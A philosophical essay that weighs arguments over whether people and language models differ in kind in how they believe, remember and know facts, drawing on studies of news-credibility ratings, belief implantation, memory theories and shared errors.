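Experiments can show that people and language models respond differently to sources, repetition and corrections. Whether these are differences in kind also depends on what counts as believing, remembering or knowing something. Three arguments for a difference in kind each rest on one of these ideas. Each has a good reply, but no reply shows that people and models store facts in the same way. The opposite argument, that people and models share too many mistakes to differ in kind, is weaker than it seems because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

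### Models as systems that complete patterns

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argue roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a system must be able to form a view of what is the case, test it and revise it.
2. A language model only continues text in whatever way its training makes probable.
3. More data and more weights make these probabilities more exact but leave the calculation the same.
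4. So models have no beliefs, and larger ones would have none either.

They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a stage in a model, and find a "fault line" at every one.

| Fault line | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions in a situation | Cut text into tokens |
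| Experience | Use remembered events, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have happened instead | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
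| Value | Have morals, an identity and real consequences at stake | Have nothing at stake |

Some of these contrasts hold up well. A pupil who names the wrong capital can lose her classmates' trust, and a model has no comparable stake in its answer. The claim about metacognition is harder to defend, because models can decline to answer, and some assign their answers probabilities that match how often they are right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard a model's "I'm not sure" as a linguistic construction with no internal signal of confidence behind it. That could be true of the phrase, but it does not explain why the probabilities are well calibrated.

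The second premise relies on describing text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which each step has a probability. Nothing in the walk marks a continuation as true, so on this account a model produces correct answers and hallucinations in the same way. Krestnikov's experiments partly support this. His models showed no preference for the truth when the errors followed one consistent rule, but his largest model showed some preference for it when the errors were random.

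The description also leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities, which depend on the whole context, as the paper's formula shows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. No table could cover that many contexts, so the model has to calculate the probabilities, and that calculation might involve something like a view of the world. A person dictating a letter also produces one word after another, with probabilities that depend on the words so far, but this doesn't show that she has no beliefs. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a critique of the seven-stage argument, calls the argument "a sound warning built on the wrong comparison".

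### Fifty people and six models rate the news

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment that seems to support the argument. Fifty people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. He reports that even when the models reached conclusions similar to people's, their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts, earlier events and experience.

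The published study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), does not show this as directly. It did not compare the 50 people with all six models. In one part, it compared the six models' judgements of the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites with NewsGuard's ratings. The models identified 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites, but two of them also classed about a third of the reliable ones as unreliable.

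In the other part, the people followed the same procedure as a set of agents that all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose and ranked five of six criteria for judging a news site, then looked at each site's homepage and up to two articles. The comparison covered 27 Italian sites. The model's verdicts mostly matched people's on the unreliable sites, but it classed as unreliable 77 per cent of the sites that people considered reliable. People's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

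People and the model both ranked factual accuracy first. The model usually put transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while people often put it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

The ratings therefore differed as well as the criteria. Even if the ratings had matched, different justifications would be weak evidence of a different process. Both people and the model ranked the criteria before looking at any sites, so the rankings show what they treated as important in general, not what determined a particular verdict. People's explanations of their own choices are also unreliable. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

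Loru and colleagues infer from indirect evidence, including keywords that the models supplied to explain their ratings, that the models relied on associations between words. More informatively, the models did almost as well with only a site's address as with its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the homepage, where 1 is perfect. The model must have used something it had already stored about these sites. But people do this too when they call the BBC reliable without opening its website, and Scientific American lists expectations about the source among the things people normally consider.

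A better test changes one feature and checks whether the verdict changes. Schuster and colleagues did this for models by making conflicting claims equally plausible and controlling for the order of the answers, to isolate the effect of the source. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) gave people and three newer models the same comments on news headlines, some labelled as the work of a person, an AI system or both. The labels biased people's judgements of the comments' logic more than they biased the models'. This is a difference of degree, in how strongly a cue affects each of them.

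### Belief as a matter of what a system does

The main reply rejects the first premise. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs if and only if treating it as a rational system with beliefs and desires explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that such an explanation must be simpler than the alternatives and still predict what the system would do in many circumstances. An apple does not count as wanting to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply and predicts more. But when a woman buys coffee, her desire for it and her belief that the shop sells it explain her behaviour far more simply than a description of her cells would.

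On this view, Slocum and colleagues' experiments on belief depth are evidence that models have beliefs. A model trained on documents with a false baking temperature used it in several unrelated tasks and defended it against objections. The single claim that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F predicts all of this. The model works by predicting tokens, but that matters no more than the fact that the woman's brain works by cells firing.

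However, a model that only supposed a claim was true could also show some of this behaviour. A novelist can describe life in a world where cakes bake at 450°F without believing that they do. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports attempts to argue models out of their claims, for example by telling them that a system which learned everything from data should be equally uncertain about all of it. One model endorsed a false claim and then produced an explanation that fitted it, but the paper acknowledges that the model might only have been reasoning from a supposition.

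One way to tell a belief from a supposition is to see whether it persists when the pretence ends. Most of the facts implanted in the weights of Slocum's models persisted, but facts given only in the prompt often did not. By this test, facts in the weights behave more like beliefs, and facts in the prompt behave more like suppositions.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would probably not be persuaded, because they define belief partly by the process that produces it and say the problem remains even when a model's answers are accurate. An interpretationist would attribute beliefs to a model whatever the process, as long as doing so explained its behaviour. More experiments cannot resolve that disagreement, but they can test narrower claims, such as whether models can withhold an answer.

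### Remembering and one's own past

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in 1966 that someone remembers an event only if her experience of it caused her to represent it later. *Beyond the causal theory?*, by Michaelian and Robins, explains that a memory trace has to sustain this causal connection. The theory became dominant partly because it seemed to separate remembering from imagining. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who believes he is inventing a farmyard, although his parents recognise it as one he saw in childhood. He is remembering without knowing it if that experience produced the picture, but only imagining if the resemblance is a coincidence, however accurate the picture is.

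The theory suggests an argument about models:

1. Remembering requires a causal connection to one's own past experience.
2. A model has no experiences of its own.
3. So whatever a model's weights contain, it is not memory.

The novelist Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing weights with DNA, calling both "an inheritance". He was writing after Claude invented three commands in a row for a programming library. Sloan would have guessed the same names, but did not use them because he had no sense of having learned them. He admits he cannot say when and where he learned every command he knows, but thinks some trace of the learning remains. He compares a model's context to a pad of notes that someone finds on waking in a hotel room and cannot remember writing.

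The philosopher Christoph Hoerl similarly notes that someone reading her own diary may either learn of an event she has completely forgotten or be reminded of it. If she is reminded, he argues, something other than the diary entry must enable her to represent the event, and a memory trace is the obvious candidate.

One reply is that this argument concerns episodic memory, and much of what people know does not depend on their own experience of it. Everyone who knows their date of birth learned it from other people or from a document, and most have forgotten when they learned it. Martin and Deutscher mainly analysed memory for events, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people ordinarily use "memory" for several related concepts.

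For facts, a more suitable condition would be that learning the fact causes the later answer. Models seem to meet it, since training on pages about Canberra changes the weights that later produce "Canberra". The comparison with DNA is weakest here, because a pupil's genes do not come to record the capital of Australia when she learns it. Sloan could reply that training happens before the model has any life of its own, so it is more like evolution than learning. The disagreement is then about whether training belongs to the model's own past, and it is hard to see what evidence could decide that.

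His more practical claim, that people know when to avoid guessing because they remember learning things, is easier to test. In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire asked people with amnesia to predict whether they would recognise answers they could not recall. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually linked to alcohol abuse, did badly, but the other patients did about as well as people without amnesia. People therefore seem able to sense what they know without a good memory of learning it, although some patients may have kept older memories of learning things.

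Another reply is that even remembering events doesn't require meeting the causal condition. In *Generative memory* (2011), Michaelian defended an updated causal theory that allowed for the way people reconstruct events at recall, but in his 2016 book *Mental Time Travel* he replaced it with a simulation theory. On this theory, remembering is imagining an event from one's personal past, using a system that does this reliably, so someone could remember a childhood birthday party even if everything in her present picture of it came from her relatives.

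The simulation theory weakens the first premise because it does not require a trace of the particular event. But it still requires a system that aims to represent its own past. A model that answers "Canberra" is not doing that, so its answer is not an episodic memory even under this theory.

Critics of the causal theory also point out that many past experiences can shape a single memory trace, which makes it difficult to say which event the trace preserves. Langland-Hassan defends the theory against this objection in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. Many documents likewise change the same weights in a language model. This overlap can't rule out weights as memory without also implying that people don't remember.

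### Models as libraries

A third argument allows that models contain knowledge but denies that they know anything:

1. A library preserves and passes on what people have written, but it knows nothing itself.
2. A language model also passes on what people have written, in a reorganised form, and it cannot observe the world and revise its picture of it.
3. So a model transmits knowledge without possessing it.

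Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. People can act on a changing world, revise their ideas as evidence accumulates and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues think current large models cannot do these things and that scaling up the same designs will not change this, though they accept that some other artificial system might one day. Shalizi (2025), one of the group, describes models more as "a new form of information retrieval" than as minds. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell repeat that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

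An obvious objection to the library view is that models write sentences found in no library. Lederman and Mahowald first show how a defender of the view could reply. When a photocopier reproduces the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the copy refers to Shakespeare only because the original did. They call this derivative meaning, and new sentences can have it too. A simple program that swaps names might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps unprecedented but still means something because its words and structure come from human writing. Models presumably inherit meaning in a similar way, since they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish when trained on gibberish.

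People and models both get words from other people, so this cannot be what separates them. Many philosophers hold that people can refer to Shakespeare because a chain of speakers, running through their teachers and their teachers' teachers, connects them to him. A model's training text also connects it to him, though philosophers disagree about whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the way this view requires.

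### Names and conclusions that were not in the text

Lederman and Mahowald raise another objection, which they find more serious. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so its reference cannot have come from the training text.

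Perhaps the reference comes from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intentions might supply the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training could probably do the task too |
| The developers | The same model could have been built for a different purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are |
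| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process might happen to produce the same prompt |
| The reader | A reader could also understand a sentence that the wind had blown into sand, although it means nothing |

They consider the last candidate the most promising. If none of the four works, a simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Someone who gives interpretationism some credence should then become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. On their view, having beliefs does not require great intelligence, since they also attribute beliefs to rabbits and spiders. They assume that models can do such tasks, but did not measure how reliably models do them.

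Models can also draw conclusions that are not stated in their training text. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer other questions about it. A library might contain the same list of distances, but a reader would have to work out which city it was.

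One reply is that combining scattered information is not enough for knowledge. A market price combines information from many buyers and sellers, none of whom has all of it, yet we need not suppose that the market knows anything. But a price is a single number, while Treutlein's model could use its conclusion in other answers. Models do sometimes fail to use facts they have stored, however. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name her son when given her name.

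The disagreement is partly about which abilities knowledge requires. Farrell and colleagues emphasise contact with the world and revision in response to evidence, while Lederman and Mahowald ask which explanation of the model's behaviour is best. Giving a model a camera or letting it change its own weights might weaken the library argument, but it would not settle how much simpler an explanation in terms of beliefs has to be to count as the best one.

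### Whether shared errors show a shared mechanism

People and models each store many facts in a single set of connections, put answers together during recall, and become more likely to state a claim after meeting it repeatedly. They also make some of the same mistakes. If these similarities show that people and models work in the same basic way, presumably they differ only in degree.

That inference is doubtful, because similar abilities can have different causes. Human and octopus eyes both focus an image with a lens, although they evolved separately. The human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, but the octopus eye has none because its nerve fibres run behind the retina. Different errors can therefore show that two systems with the same ability are built differently.

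An error that people and a language model share is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if the model would be unlikely to make it otherwise. Suppose the model would make the error with a probability of 0.9 if it worked as people do, and 0.6 if it did not, because many people have written the same mistake. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should be 60 per cent confident of a shared mechanism. If the second probability were 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and that confidence should be 90 per cent. A model that gives Sydney as Australia's capital therefore provides little evidence, because it may have learned the mistake from its training text. An error that follows the human pattern but that nobody has written down would be much better evidence.

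Loru and colleagues suggest that people and models share a bias towards scepticism. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 studies with more than 195,000 participants, in which people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. The models they tested also rejected many reliable sites. But this may be because NewsGuard considers who owns a site and how it corrects mistakes, which a homepage does not always show. In the experiment, people and the model preferred different criteria, so a similar bias may have had different causes.

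It is more useful to check whether the details of a shared error match.

| Shared error | Detail to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of who supplied a word | Whether closely related words cause more errors | False memories increase in people, but relatedness hardly affected the six models tested |
| Giving repeated claims too much weight | Whether reports from one source count about as much as reports from several | Broadly true of both |
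| Forgetting old material after learning something new | How much of the old material survives | People kept over half of a list of word pairs, while a simple neural network lost almost all of it |
| Recognising a fact but failing to recall it | Whether being shown the answer helps | True of both |

The similarities between people and language models are not very informative. Recognition is easier than recall for almost any system, and repetition could work through ease of processing in people but through trained probabilities in models. The differences are evidence against a single shared mechanism, but they were found in small networks or older models, and replay can reduce forgetting in a network.

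Different mechanisms would not prove a difference in kind. People and octopuses both see, though their eyes are built differently. Likewise, people and models could recall facts by different mechanisms and still perform the same operation.
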